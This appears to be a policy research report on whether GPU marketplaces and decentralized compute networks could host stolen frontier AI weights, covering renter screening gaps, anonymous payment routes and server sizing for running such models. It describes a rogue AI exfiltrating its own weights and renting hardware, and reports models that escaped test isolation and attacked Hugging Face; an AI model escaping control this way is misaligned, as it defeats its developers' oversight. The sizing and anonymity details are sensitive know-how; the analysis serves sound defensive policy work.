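# Decentralized GPU networks and peer-to-peer compute marketplaces as places to run stolen AI models

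## Why rented GPUs matter once model weights are stolen

Graphics processing units (GPUs) are the chips that do most of the computing in modern artificial intelligence. They are expensive, and many people who need them rent by the hour instead of buying. The best-known suppliers are the large cloud companies, which rent out machines in their own data centres. A looser market offers hardware from many owners through three main kinds of venue. A GPU marketplace is a company that matches renters with other people's GPUs and usually handles the payment. A decentralized compute network uses software rules, often on a blockchain, to match renters with GPUs and handle payment. A small independent provider is a firm or person that rents out a small number of GPUs directly. In each case, the host is whoever owns or operates the machine, and the renter is whoever pays to use it.

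These networks and marketplaces matter for security policy because someone with a stolen copy of a frontier AI model, meaning a model at or beyond the best of its time, could rent hardware there to run it.

### What a thief has and what is still missing

A trained model is a very large file of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights until the model produces good output, and afterwards they stay fixed. Using the model, which engineers call inference, means loading the weights into the memory of one or more GPUs and passing a user's text through them.

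The weights are worth stealing because they hold the result of nearly all the expensive work. In a study of how AI companies could protect their weights, the US research organisation RAND (2024) identified only two other things a thief would need, the model's architecture and computing power for inference. The architecture, which is the plan for how the numbers fit together, is harder to keep secret than the weights, and a thief might work it out from their structure. With both, the thief can use the model without the restrictions and monitoring that its developer would normally apply.

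An ordinary computer cannot run a stolen frontier model. RAND put the storage that frontier models need in the terabytes, far beyond the memory of a single GPU. Quantization narrows the gap by storing each weight with fewer bits. A model kept at 4 bits per weight takes about a quarter of the space it took at 16, though its output is somewhat worse. Kembery (2024), in *Towards Responsibly Governing AI Proliferation*, listed quantization among several techniques that could put advanced capabilities within reach of people with much less computing power, and argued that rules built around huge, visible computing clusters would weaken as a result. Even a compressed frontier model needs powerful hardware, which the thief has to buy, rent or break into.

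Running a stolen model takes much less computing power than training one. To train a model on a vast body of text within months, a developer spreads the work over thousands of GPUs running in sync. A single running copy of the model only needs enough GPUs to hold the weights and keep up with its users' requests. The natural unit of hardware for a copy is the server, a single machine with several GPUs, typically eight.

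Running a model costs far less than training it. RAND's figures put the training of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at thousands of GPU-years and a reported $78 million, and inference at less than half a US cent per thousand tokens, the word fragments that language models process. At that price, $78 million would buy more than 15 trillion tokens of output. The figures are old, and a price per token assumes hardware that stays busy, whereas someone renting a whole server also pays for idle hours, but no plausible correction would close the gap. *CloakLM* (2026), a paper on protecting weights while a model is in service, calls the marginal cost of serving a stolen model negligible. That description fits a competitor with servers already running better than a newcomer who has none.

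*CloakLM* also notes that training tends to happen on uniform, purpose-built clusters, while legitimate inference already runs on rented chips, in shared data centres and across many regions. This implies that a customer who rents a server to run a model would not look unusual.

The harm a theft adds depends on how much more the stolen model can do than the best freely available one. Anyone can download capable open-weight models, whose developers publish the weights, and run them on the same rented machines. *Beyond Training* (2026), a survey of ways to govern AI at the point of use, reports an argument that such models have already made control through computing power partly obsolete. Screening renters for stolen models achieves little if the stolen model is only slightly more capable than the free ones. The reason to act is that a stolen model may be able to do something dangerous that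 no public model can.

### Why chip controls leave rental open

The United States restricts the sale of advanced AI chips to China and some other countries. Such restrictions apply to chips that cross a border, but a rented chip stays where it is and only data travels.

*Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief by the think tank IAPS, describes a gap in US export controls that the bill of that name is meant to address. The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the US Commerce Department that runs export controls, has held in advisory opinions since 2009 that its authority does not extend to cloud services. A buyer barred from owning a chip could therefore still use one remotely. The brief cites reports that China might be remotely accessing computing power equal to that of 670,000 Nvidia H100 GPUs, which would raise its total access to advanced AI computing by about 60 percent.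 The brief describes the gap as it stood before a US rule of November 2026.

Rented chips are also easier to regulate than exported ones, which nobody can recall. A provider can cut off a rental at any moment and already counts each customer's hours for billing. *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers* (Egan and Heim, 2023) centres its proposal on this advantage. It recommends that the US government require providers to identify customers who use very large amounts of computing power and to report the high-risk ones.

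Their scheme covered training and excluded the computing used for deployment. They also remarked that a Chinese actor's use of one or a few export-controlled chips was unlikely to worry the United States, since it would give no advantage over what China could already do. That reasoning holds for someone who has to train a model from scratch, but not for someone who already has a finished frontier model and only needs chips to run it. A quantity of chips that was harmless in 2023, on the assumption that the model still had to be trained, may be enough to run a finished one.

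Proposals for international agreements also overlook small deployments. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) considers monitoring data centres above a threshold of 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 H100-equivalents, but doesn't settle on one. A server with eight H100s is less than a hundredth of the lowest threshold. The paper also explains that inference is hard to police because a monitor has to cover every running instance, and missing one defeats the purpose. It suggests keeping a model's weights inside a very small number of buildings, but once a thief has a copy, that no longer works and the hardware is the main thing left to monitor.

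### What customer screening means

Customer screening means identifying and verifying renters, and the people who own any companies that rent, before or during service. The practice and its usual name, know-your-customer (KYC), come from banks. Egan and Heim noted in 2023 that US cloud providers were not required to actively verify customers' identities before giving them access to advanced AI computing.

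Whether a venue is "unscreened" is a matter of degree. An email address shows only that the renter controls a mailbox. A payment card connects the rental to an account that a bank opened after its own checks, although the cardholder and the renter may be different people. If the venue matches the renter to an official document, investigators have a name to follow up. When the renter is a company, that name may belong to an employee or a nominee, and the venue has to verify the company's ownership to find out who controls it. A rule that only told venues to "screen" renters would leave open which of these checks it required, and each stricter check puts a greater burden on hosts and honest renters.

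*Beyond Training* relays the concern that monitoring individual uses of a model intrudes on privacy more directly than monitoring training runs does. Screening renters by checking who is paying avoids most of that intrusion, but it doesn't reveal what they run.

It is less clear how well identity checks suit inference. *Beyond Training* contrasts the customers of a training-side scheme, who are large, easy to identify and committed to long jobs, with the many small, often automated requests that an inference-side scheme would face. The second description fits a company selling access to its own model, but neither fits someone running a stolen model on a rented server. The host sees one account and a moderate bill, and may not see the requests, which go to the renter's own copy of the model.

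### Three possible users

How much hardware a holder of stolen weights would want depends on who it is, and the range covers several orders of magnitude.

A criminal group is the smallest case, since one or a few running copies of a model could support fraud or break-ins. Criminals want AI models they do not have to account for. Markovic (2026), in *Hackers hijack exposed AI models to launch cyberattacks at victims’ expense*, reports on attackers who built an AI agent that takes over other people's exposed models and uses them to steal credentials and mine cryptocurrency. The case is evidence of demand, and also that hijacking hosted models can substitute for renting GPUs, but it involves no theft of weights.

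A state programme could want to run thousands of copies at once, for cyber operations, surveillance or its own AI research. It also has the most alternatives of the three users, including its own data centres and large leases abroad, so it may have little interest in a scattered market of small hosts. It is, however, the most credible thief of the three. RAND defined five security levels for AI companies, each meant to withstand a more capable class of attacker, with the best-resourced state operations at the top. According to Mehta (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic Cybersecurity Gaps Raise Concerns Over China-Backed Hackers*, the Financial Times reported in December 2026 that security assessments placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or below the third level, which may be adequate against criminals but could fall short against skilled state hackers. A file that a state has stolen can also leak again,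 so a criminal group could end up running a model it could not have stolen itself.

The remaining user is an AI system running itself without permission, after obtaining a copy of its own weights and finding hardware for it. It could start with a single copy and grow from there. Egan and Heim raised this possibility in a footnote, comparing the system to a computer worm looking for more machines, and wanted providers to verify that every customer is a legitimate legal entity. Of the three users, this one would have the most trouble with a real identity check because it has no legal identity to present.

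How far rogue AI agents could spread is a matter of judgement. In a November 2024 post excerpted on the Longterm Wiki, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, found no decisive barrier to such agents reaching the equivalent of thousands or even millions of human workers. Its researchers had expected the agents to struggle to earn money and to get GPUs without legal standing, but changed their minds on both. They estimated that 5 percent of the market in one type of email fraud against businesses would bring in hundreds of millions of dollars a year. Their argument is about what would be possible and is not based on an observed case. Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues wrote in *Signals in the Noise* (June 2026) that an agent would need abilities that current systems had not fully shown in order to escape and gather resources by itself, and that nobody had confirmed a real incident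 of AI operating outside human control.

A partial precedent came the following month. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, detected an autonomous attack on its systems, which OpenAI then traced to its own models. OpenAI says in *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* that the models got around controls meant to isolate them during cybersecurity tests, and that nobody had instructed them to target Hugging Face. Breaking out of a test is still some way from a model stealing its own weights and paying for a server.

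Bollinger and colleagues also doubt that stolen weights deserve so much attention. They argue that as models rely on more compute at inference, weight theft becomes less of a concern than what an agent does with ordinary paid access, and that frontier-level reasoning has to run through a few cloud providers, where monitors could look for it. Whether that holds depends on how much suitable hardware exists outside those providers, which one can try to count.

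### What an assessment has to settle

No public report as of early December 2026 appears to describe a stolen frontier model running on rented GPUs, and the assessment does not assume that one exists. The closest events involve leaks, unauthorised access and distillation. RAND counted one case, arguably two, in which a model among the most capable of its day leaked and could not be recovered, citing press reports about Meta in 2023 and the French developer Mistral in 2024. The Week's *AI arms race* reports that a group of users gained unauthorised access to Anthropic's restricted model Claude Mythos Preview through a vendor in 2026, but it does not mention any theft of the model's weights. The US government warning covered in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) concerned distillation, in which a firm copies the abilities of someone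 else's model by training its own on that model's answers, without taking the weights. The lack of a public case is only mild reassurance, since according to RAND most of the sophisticated groups behind such intrusions go undiscovered for years.

Analysts and rule-makers therefore have to work from capacity and law instead of from incidents. They need to know how much capacity marketplaces, decentralized networks and small providers actually offer for running a compressed version of a stolen frontier model, and whether a customer-screening requirement could cover them.

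This report first covers who owns the hardware, who matches it to renters and who takes the money, because those facts determine what there is to count and whom a law could bind. It then sets out the hardware needed to run one copy of a model, since a total number of GPUs means little without that figure. The count of usable capacity applies that requirement to machines that are real, online, available to rent and suitably configured. The report then examines whether any existing legal duty applies to a rental large enough to run one copy. If none does, a rule-maker has to choose who must screen and above what size of rental, and then check whether the duty would still work when the host is abroad or no company runs the network.

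## Who owns, matches and pays for the hardware

In a GPU rental, someone generally offers a machine, a renter finds it and pays, the renter's software starts, and the rental eventually ends. A large cloud company handles all of these steps itself, while marketplaces and decentralized networks divide them among several parties. The company that takes the renter's money may own no machines, and the machine's owner may not know who is using it.

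### A rental on Vast.ai

Customers of the marketplace Vast.ai contract with Vast.ai Inc., which gives a Los Angeles address in its *Data Processing Agreement*. To become a host, someone installs Linux, graphics drivers and Vast.ai's hosting software, and accepts a hosting agreement. The host then publishes an offer with a price per GPU-hour, a date until which the machine will stay available, and the smallest number of GPUs that one customer can rent. The owner of an eight-GPU server can rent it out whole or split it among several customers.

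A Vast.ai renter opens an account, confirms an email address, buys credit and searches the offers by GPU type, number, location and price. Accepting an offer creates a contract that fixes the price, hardware and end date, and the host cannot cancel it by withdrawing the listing. The host does not approve renters, so only Vast.ai and its payment companies can check them before a rental begins.

Card details go straight to the payment processor Stripe, so Vast.ai does not see or store the card number. Other processors handle cryptocurrency. An investigator would have to combine information from the processor, which has the payment details, Vast.ai, which has the account and its usage, and the host, which has the machine.

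The renter's programs run in a container, a package of software that the operating system keeps separate from other customers' programs on the same machine. Vast.ai bills for GPU time, storage and data transferred in or out, so it meters all three. Loading a stolen frontier model would therefore show up as a very large download, but so would loading a big open-weight model, which Vast.ai encourages customers to do. *Vast.ai GPU Cloud Computing Resources (2025)* lists guides to running Llama 4 and DeepSeek's models.

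The rental stops when the renter deletes it, the credit runs out or the contract reaches its end date. According to the company's *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, deletion destroys the customer's data immediately. Investigators who arrived later might find billing records but probably not the model itself.

A host who becomes suspicious during a rental has few options. Vast.ai expects hosts to honour every contract to its end and gives them no established way to message a renter. The *Supplier Hosting Agreement* of TensorDock, another marketplace, lets a host ask to end the contract if there is documented evidence of illegal activity. TensorDock then gets 14 days of free access to move the customer's data to another supplier. A host who never looks inside a customer's rental is unlikely to have such evidence.

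The research firm SemiAnalysis tests and grades GPU clouds in a series called ClusterMAX, and its reviewers tried Vast.ai as customers. *Vast.ai*, by Nanos, Nishball and Patel, gave the marketplace a Bronze, the lowest grade at which the firm still directly recommends a service. The reviewers reported that customers could pay by card through Stripe or with cryptocurrency through Coinbase or Crypto.com. Customers could generally learn a host's country but not its name. The reviewers' first machine was in Czechia, and they had to guess from its internet address which company ran it. They could log in only to a container, not to a virtual machine or the bare server, which ruled out the standard tools for spreading one job over many machines. Vast.ai also arranges clusters on request, but the reviewers had not been able to try one. They found reliability and performance unpredictable and thought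 the service best suited to individual developers and hobbyists.

The reviewers graded quality of service, not security, and don't appear to have tested many machines. Their review, part of ClusterMAX 2.0, may also be out of date. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) presented a new round of tests in September 2026, and Vast.ai's guidance to hosts now favours machines that can also run virtual machines. If the container-only limit still holds, it is a real obstacle for someone who wants many servers to work as one, but much less of one for someone who needs a single server.

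### A rental on Akash

Akash is a decentralized compute network that runs on a blockchain, a shared public record that no single party controls. Akash Network's *Providers & Leases* describes how the network matches renters with hosts. A host registers its capacity, prices and location on the blockchain. A renter posts an order for the computing power, memory and storage a job needs. Each host's software checks the order against its free capacity and bids automatically, mostly within 30 to 120 seconds. The renter picks a bid, and the blockchain records a lease.

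The renter then sends the host a manifest, the detailed instructions for what to run, over a direct encrypted connection. The renter's deposit is held in escrow on the blockchain and pays the host a fixed amount for each new block, roughly every six seconds. When the deposit runs out, the renter's programs stop. Either side can also end the lease early. According to Akash Network's *Akash Provider FAQ and Guide*, a host that closes its bid shuts down the renter's application.

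Akash is more open than Vast.ai in one respect, because anyone can look up which wallet (cryptocurrency account) leased what from which host and at what price. Neither this record nor the host's dashboard includes the name of the wallet's owner. According to Akash Network, the dashboard lists the owner's wallet, the spending and the number of leased resources. The host learns more from the manifest, which identifies the renter's software and, if the software is private, includes the credentials to fetch it.

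Hosts authenticate renters' accounts, but this doesn't identify the people behind them. According to Akash Network's *How does Security work on Akash?*, each account creates a digital certificate before it deploys anything, and the host uses the certificate to confirm that instructions come from the account that holds the lease.

Akash Network's *Trusted Providers* (2020) describes a "permission-less network" in which any renter with a valid key can buy from any host with enough capacity, with no broker in between. According to the proposal, this makes it hard to filter out bad actors. It would let renters restrict themselves to hosts that a trusted third party has vouched for, but it offers hosts no equivalent protection from renters. A host could refuse to bid or could close a lease, but it would have little more than a wallet address and a manifest to judge by.

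Companies still have a limited role in the network. Akash Network has announced card payments through a website called Akash Console, so a cardholder is on record somewhere for renters who pay that way. Overclock Labs, a US company, runs a scheme that lets people rent out gaming GPUs from home. Its *Terms of Service* (2026) require these hosts to provide a name, an email address and a wallet, and to declare that they are not subject to US sanctions. The company can remove a host whose machine misreports its specifications.

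io.net, another decentralized network, has a more conventional checkout. It accepts cards, a dollar-linked cryptocurrency and its own token, and bills by the second. Customers who spend more than $5,000 a month can pay by wire transfer and receive invoices with 30 days to pay. By its own account, 95 percent of users pay in dollars or the dollar-linked coin. On io.net, "decentralized" describes the ownership of the hardware better than it describes the billing, and a billing department is one place where somebody could ask who the customer is.

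### Renting from a small provider

A small independent cloud provider, such as Hot Aisle, does nearly everything itself. It advertises its machines, takes payment, gives the customer access and ends that access when the rental is over. Hot Aisle's *Terms of Service* form a direct contract between the company and its customer, together with an acceptable use policy and, where privacy law requires one, a data processing agreement. A provider like this has the account details, the payment and the hardware, and it can question customers before giving them a login. However, it may not have anyone on staff who knows how to examine a foreign company's ownership papers.

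The firm that rents out a machine may not own it. The Information's *Some AI Developers Are Renting Out Servers They Don’t Need* reports, citing brokers, that some AI startups have rented more servers than they need and are quietly trying to rent them out. A similar arrangement can exist on Akash, where hosts state which facility or cloud company houses their equipment. In both cases, a larger supplier may have a contract with the host but know nothing about the renter.

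*Nvidia sellers reportedly bar neoclouds from renting to Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) relays a CNBC report that, following a new US chip rule, sellers of Nvidia chips have refused to supply neoclouds, the newer companies that specialise in renting out GPUs, if any of the capacity goes to Chinese firms. A provider that hopes to buy more chips now has a commercial reason to find out who its customers are and who owns them. But the sellers' condition concerns only nationality, and it will hardly affect a host that already has all the GPUs it wants.

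### Networks that sell answers

Some decentralized networks sell the output of AI models instead of renting out machines. Bittensor, the best-known example, consists of many smaller networks, each devoted to one kind of digital work. In a network that produces text, suppliers called miners run models on hardware they arrange themselves. Participants called validators score the results, and the system pays miners in Bittensor's own token according to the scores.

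Customers of such a service send in questions and get back answers. They don't control the machines and can't load models onto them, so the service is no use to someone who needs hardware to run stolen weights. A thief could join as a miner and sell the stolen model's answers, but would have to supply the hardware.

The seller of answers can also see the conversation, which a host who rents out a whole machine normally cannot. The seller has to process each request, so it can set rules about requests and enforce them. Akash Network's *Terms of Service* for AkashChat, a chatbot, forbid generating malware and reserve the right to review content.

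Brand names are a poor guide to the kind of service offered. Akash rents machines and also has a chatbot, and some of the networks within Bittensor rent out GPUs. Anyone counting capacity or drafting a rule needs to ask whether customers can load software and weights they choose.

### Checks on hosts and checks on renters

Most of the verification these venues advertise concerns hosts. On Vast.ai, a "verified" machine has done well in automated assessments of its reliability, hardware, network and speed. Verification also depends on supply and demand, so a sound machine of a type that few renters want may not get the label. Vast.ai's compliance page still describes manual testing of verified hosts, but its guidance to hosts calls the process fully automated. Either way, the label indicates that the machine works and provides no information about who rents it.

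Vast.ai vets the data centres in its "Secure Cloud" category more closely. They must hold at least ISO 27001, an international certification for managing information security, and sign an additional data agreement. According to *Our Commitment to Security and Compliance*, the company also compiles documents on each data centre's identity, ownership structure and source of funds, much as a bank does for a corporate customer. Vast.ai therefore already has some practice at the kind of check that a screening rule might demand, but it applies that check to suppliers rather than customers.

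Akash Network's "audited" badge is similar. To earn it, a host must publish an organisation name, a working email address, a location and a Discord username. It must also meet minimum standards for processors, memory and network speed, and run a benchmark that often takes about an hour. Akash sets no minimum number of GPUs, and a host may give its location as a home or an office.

A newer design from Akash Network would replace the badge with five levels of verification for hosts. At the lowest level, a host is only registered and reachable. At the second, an auditor links the operator to a business registration, a web domain or a digital credential. Hosts at the top three levels put up collateral that they can lose for misrepresenting their hardware, and the highest level also requires a business registration and an independent audit of the physical site.

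The imbalance has a commercial explanation. A renter pays a stranger and hands over data, so a venue that cannot vouch for its hosts will lose customers. The host risks much less because renters usually pay first: Vast.ai sells credit in advance, Akash holds a deposit, and SF Compute, another marketplace, requires payment before the delivery date. A seller has the ordinary business reason to find out who its customers are only when it extends credit, as io.net does with its monthly invoices.

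Venues check renters in a few ways. Some rely on a contract term. SF Compute provides its marketplace only as US export controls and sanctions allow. Others ask for a declaration and keep the right to follow up. Customers of NEAR AI, which runs a cloud service for AI, state that they are not under US sanctions, and the company may require identity documents to confirm it. A dishonest renter faces no immediate penalty for a false declaration, but it gives the company grounds to close the account later.

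A third approach is to check customers according to risk. The hosting company ServerAstra's *Customer Verification & Crypto Payment Information Policy (KYC, Fraud, Travel Rule)* (2026) describes automated checks for payment fraud, abuse, and inconsistencies in a customer's name, address, country and company details. Staff step in when needed, and the company may ask for more information about cryptocurrency payments that it converts through regulated exchanges. Its main concerns are fraud and chargebacks, and a renter with clean documents and steady payments would probably raise neither.

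The strictest rules make identification mandatory. MicroDC's *Terms of Service* (2026) require both hosts and renters on its peer-to-peer platform to confirm an email address and phone number, upload a government identity document and pass a liveness check, which tests whether a real person is in front of the camera. This shows that a platform like this can impose such checks, but not whether customers will accept them, because it is unclear how much business MicroDC does.

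### What the renter gives up

Renting from a stranger exposes whatever the renter loads onto the machine. A model's weights normally pass through the machine's disk and main memory on their way to the GPUs. Containers protect customers from one another but offer little protection from the host, who administers the operating system underneath. *Security Model*, by Cohere, which sells AI models to businesses, treats the infrastructure provider as able to read anything in the machine's memory unless the machine uses confidential computing, which can hide a workload from the host. A host with the necessary skill could therefore copy a stolen model.

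Vast.ai says hosts have "limited incentive" to pry into customers' data, because a host needs time to earn verified status, would risk its reputation, and would have to spend effort finding out which customers' data is worth taking. This is plausible for ordinary data, but frontier weights would be worth much more to a host that recognised them. The same reasons suggest that most hosts would never notice a stolen model on their machines.

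Hosts may also deliver less than they promise. In its new verification design, Akash Network assumes that a host controls the machine that reports on its hardware and can falsify those reports. A host can also cheat without faking any hardware, simply by advertising eight GPUs when other customers are already using four of them. The design's main safeguard is to run real work on the machine and measure its speed.

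Rented machines can also become unavailable. Vast.ai's cheapest rentals pause whenever someone else bids more. When an Akash host goes offline, Akash advises renters to wait 15 to 30 minutes before moving to another host, and recommends using several hosts for anything that has to stay available. Moving a model that takes up terabytes is slow. Akash's audit requires a connection of at least 500 megabits per second, and at that speed one terabyte takes nearly four and a half hours to transfer. Many hosts have faster connections, and quantization shrinks the file, but recovering from an interruption would still take far longer than it does for a small program.

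How much this would deter renters depends on who they are. A criminal group probably cares least about the host copying the model, because it can still make money by using the model itself. If it uses the model for fraud, it can also wait out an outage of a few hours. A host that recognised the model and reported it would worry the group more, but few hosts are likely to look.

A state programme has more to lose, because a stolen model is worth less if rivals also have it, and a rival's police or intelligence service might be able to reach an unknown host. Unreliable machines are also a bigger problem at the scale a state might want. Hardware rented on these terms may therefore suit a state only for a small operation that it wants to be able to deny.

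An AI system running itself without permission would depend on the host for its survival, since the host could copy it, alter it or turn it off. It might accept that because it had nowhere else to go. It might also avoid renting by breaking in, which screening renters would not prevent. In a September 2026 post that Nanos and colleagues reproduce, the AI researcher Ilya Sutskever warned that neoclouds have limited cybersecurity and that rogue agents would try to take one over to run more copies.

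### The case for open access

The networks' first argument for letting nearly anyone rent is price. Vast.ai advertises rentals from $0.07 an hour and says its prices are three to five times lower than those of traditional cloud companies. The comparison is the company's own, and the lowest rate presumably applies to one of the old gaming cards in its catalogue, but the lower prices matter to students, hobbyists and small firms.

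Small owners also gain. Akash Network's *Provider Overview* invites people to earn money from computing power they aren't using and presents this as a way to decentralize cloud computing. The home-hosting scheme makes the same offer to anyone with a suitable gaming GPU. Renters get a wider choice of hardware, location and price. Akash describes its approach to security as "you decide who you want to trust", and renters can set their own standards for hosts.

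The privacy argument conflicts most directly with screening. A post on Akash Network's blog lists privacy, decentralization, security and resilience as the qualities that attract blockchain enthusiasts, but says many other customers care more about convenience. People have honest reasons not to show identity papers to a company they barely know, and some have no papers that a foreign company would accept.

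Some of the benefits don't depend on anonymity. Lower prices and income for owners come from idle hardware and competition between hosts, and both could survive an identity check, though the check would be expensive relative to a rental worth a few dollars. Access without permission would not survive it. The privacy is also limited, because a renter who tells the network nothing may still be exposing data to a host whose name they don't know. That can be a poor trade-off for an ordinary customer but may be a good one for someone whose main concern is to stay unidentified, which is why this openness worries security analysts.

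The table compares the venues at each stage of a rental.

| Stage | GPU marketplace (Vast.ai) | Decentralized network (Akash) | Small provider (Hot Aisle) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Listing | Host publishes an offer on the company's site | Host registers capacity and prices on the blockchain | Provider advertises its own machines |
| Matching | Renter accepts an offer; host has no say | Hosts' software bids; renter chooses | Renter contracts directly with the provider |
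| Payment | Renter buys credit through card or cryptocurrency processors | Renter's deposit sits in escrow; a website also takes cards | Renter pays the provider |
| Start of the workload | Marketplace software starts a container on the host's machine | Renter sends instructions directly to the host | Provider hands over access |
| End | Renter deletes the rental, credit runs out or the contract expires | Either side closes the lease, or the deposit runs out | Contract ends or the provider cuts off access |
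| What each party can see | Company: account, usage and data volumes. Host: the machine | Public: wallet, price and size of the lease. Host: also the instructions and the machine | Provider: account, payment, usage and the machine |
| Who could check the renter | The company, before it sells credit or at any later point | The operator of the card-payment website; a host, with little beyond a wallet address | The provider, before it hands over access |

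## What one running copy of a frontier model needs

To run a stolen model on any of these networks or marketplaces, a renter has to fit the whole model into the memory of GPUs that can exchange data quickly. The amount of memory the model needs determines the minimum hardware, and how fast the GPUs read that memory largely determines how much work they can do.

### The memory formula

Engineers give a model's size as its number of parameters, which is another word for weights. The memory that the weights take up follows from that number and from the bits used for each weight:

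memory in gigabytes (GB) = parameters in billions × bits per weight ÷ 8

A model with one trillion parameters needs 2,000 GB of memory at 16 bits per weight, 1,000 GB at 8 bits and 500 GB at 4 bits.

Real files are somewhat larger than the formula gives because quantization usually leaves parts of a model at higher precision. Kimi K3, an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Moonshot AI, has 2.8 trillion parameters and should take 1,400 GB at 4 bits. The file takes up about 1,560 GB, or 11 percent more, according to *Kimi K3 from day zero*, a blog post by Umans, a company that runs the model. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3* lists several parts that stay above 4 bits, including the attention layers, which relate each token to the ones before it. Moonshot AI's earlier Kimi K2.6 has one trillion parameters, and Unsloth's *Kimi K2.6 GGUF* lists a full-quality file of 595 GB, which is 19 percent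 over the formula. An allowance of 20 percent covers both models.

The GPUs also need working memory for each conversation. The model stores intermediate results for every token it reads so that it doesn't have to recompute them for the next one. This store, called the KV cache, grows with the length of the conversation. SemiAnalysis' *DeepSeek V4 Pro on AgentX* reports that eight B200 GPUs running DeepSeek V4 Pro, an open-weight model of 1.6 trillion parameters, had room for about 22 million tokens of conversation, and eight of the newer B300s had room for 43 million. The eight B300s have roughly 860 GB more memory in total, which implies about 40 kilobytes per token. A conversation of 140,000 tokens, a normal length for an AI agent writing software, would take up around 6 GB.

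That figure varies by model. One person chatting with a stolen model needs almost no memory beyond what the weights take up, while dozens of agents with long histories can fill hundreds of gigabytes. Software can move some of the overflow to the server's ordinary memory, which is slower to read. In the B200 test, with 196 agent sessions running, nearly 20 percent of the reused conversation data came from the server's ordinary memory.

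### Three sizes of model, in servers

The developers of the leading closed models do not disclose their models' sizes, so the estimates here assume 1, 3 or 10 trillion parameters. At 4 bits per parameter, the weights take up 500, 1,500 or 5,000 GB.

The smallest scenario is based on Kimi K2.6, released in April 2026. The open-weight models Kimi K3 and Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max, which has 2.4 trillion parameters according to NVIDIA, are close to the middle scenario. That scenario is also the best guess for a current frontier model. Quilici, Shan and Ibarra (2026), in *AgentX*, placed Kimi K3 in the same size range as Anthropic's Claude Mythos and Fable 5, though this is an outside estimate that Anthropic has not confirmed. Kimi K3's performance also supports the comparison. When it was released in July, it came second to Claude Fable 5 on one test of office work by AI agents, according to *The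 Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (2026).

The 10-trillion scenario allows for closed models that are much larger than outsiders think, and for models to grow over the next few years. It is not based on any open model. Kimi K3 is the largest in SemiAnalysis' *Model Architectures*, a list of the open models that the firm tests.

The table shows the smallest number of servers that could hold one copy at each of these sizes, including the 20 percent allowance. Vast.ai's page *Rent NVIDIA H200 Tensor Core GPUs Now* lists 141 GB of memory for the H200, 76.5 percent more than the H100, which implies 80 GB for the H100. A server with eight H200s therefore has 1,128 GB, and one with eight H100s has 640 GB. NVIDIA specifies 1,440 GB for its eight-GPU B200 server, and Umans gives 2,304 GB for a server with eight B300s.

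| Scenario | Weights at 4 bits | With allowance | H100 servers | H200 servers | B200 servers | B300 servers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 trillion | 500 GB | 600 GB | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 trillion | 1,500 GB | 1,800 GB | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 |
| 10 trillion | 5,000 GB | 6,000 GB | 10 | 6 | 5 | 3 |

Without the allowance, the largest model would fit on eight H100 servers, five H200 servers or four B200 servers. The other entries would not change.

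The H100 entry for the smallest scenario is optimistic. Once the weights are loaded, the server has about 40 GB left for conversations and software overhead, so it could serve only a few users. Dell lists servers with H200s and B300s as compatible with Moonshot AI's *Kimi K2.6*, but none with H100s. An H200 server has ample room. SemiAnalysis fitted the model onto four B200s in *B200 NVFP4 vs H200 INT4 on Kimi K2.5/K2.6*, so one B200 server can hold two copies.

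The middle scenario depends heavily on the chip generation. Kimi K3's weights are slightly too large for one B200 server, and Umans says the model needs at least two B200 servers or one B300 server. *Kimi K3 Is Here* (2026), from vLLM, an open-source project that makes software for running models on GPUs, describes eight B300s as the easiest option. Moonshot AI itself recommends 64 or more GPUs, according to SemiAnalysis. That recommendation suits a company with many customers, because larger groups of GPUs serve each customer more cheaply, but a thief who only wants the model to run doesn't need that many.

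Older chips can have enough memory for a model of this size and still run it slowly. SemiAnalysis tried 35 configurations of Kimi K3 on H200s and lists none that reached 30 tokens per second per user. SemiAnalysis' *Kimi K3 on AgentX* explains that nobody has tuned the necessary software for the H100 and H200 generation, and treats this as a bigger obstacle than the chips themselves. A well-resourced group could do this tuning, but a small criminal group probably couldn't.

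A copy that spans two or more servers can also run in fewer places. The servers need a fast connection to each other, and container-only access, which reviewers encountered on Vast.ai, becomes a real obstacle.

### How memory speed limits output

Every model above 100 billion parameters in SemiAnalysis's list is a mixture-of-experts model. Most of the weights in such a model are in blocks called experts, and a small component called the router picks a few experts for each token at each layer. NVIDIA's *Kimi K2.6* (2026) lists 384 experts, of which the router picks eight. Kimi K2.6 uses 32 billion of its trillion parameters for each token. Kimi K3 uses 16 of 896 experts and 104 billion of 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Moonshot AI's *Kimi K3*.

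A mixture-of-experts model uses only some of its experts for each token, but the choice changes from token to token, so all of them have to be in memory. The model therefore needs as much memory as a dense model of the same size but much less computation. A total in H100-equivalents measures computing power, so it is a poor guide to how many copies a group of machines can hold.

The small active share is what makes these models fast. To produce a token, the GPUs have to read every active weight from memory, so the speed at which they can read, the memory bandwidth, sets a ceiling:

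maximum tokens per second = memory bandwidth ÷ size of the active weights

Kimi K2.6's active weights take up 16 GB at 4 bits (32 billion × 4 ÷ 8), and a server has to read them from memory for each token. An H200 server can read 38.4 terabytes per second and a B200 server can read 64, which limits a single conversation to 2,400 and 4,000 tokens per second, respectively.

No real server gets near those figures for one conversation, because the model's 61 layers have to run in order and the GPUs exchange partial results at each layer, which takes time however fast the memory is. SemiAnalysis measured Kimi K2.6 in May 2026 using requests with 8,192 input tokens and 1,024 output tokens. Each total below is the output speed per request multiplied by the number of simultaneous requests. These totals are lower than SemiAnalysis's headline throughput, which also counts input tokens.

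| Hardware | Simultaneous requests | Tokens per second for each | Total output tokens per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| H200 server | 4 | 91 | 365 |
| H200 server | 32 | 29 | 924 |
| H200 server | 64 | 17 | 1,067 |
| B200 server, same 4-bit format | 4 | 104 | 417 |
| B200 server, same 4-bit format | 64 | 26 | 1,665 |
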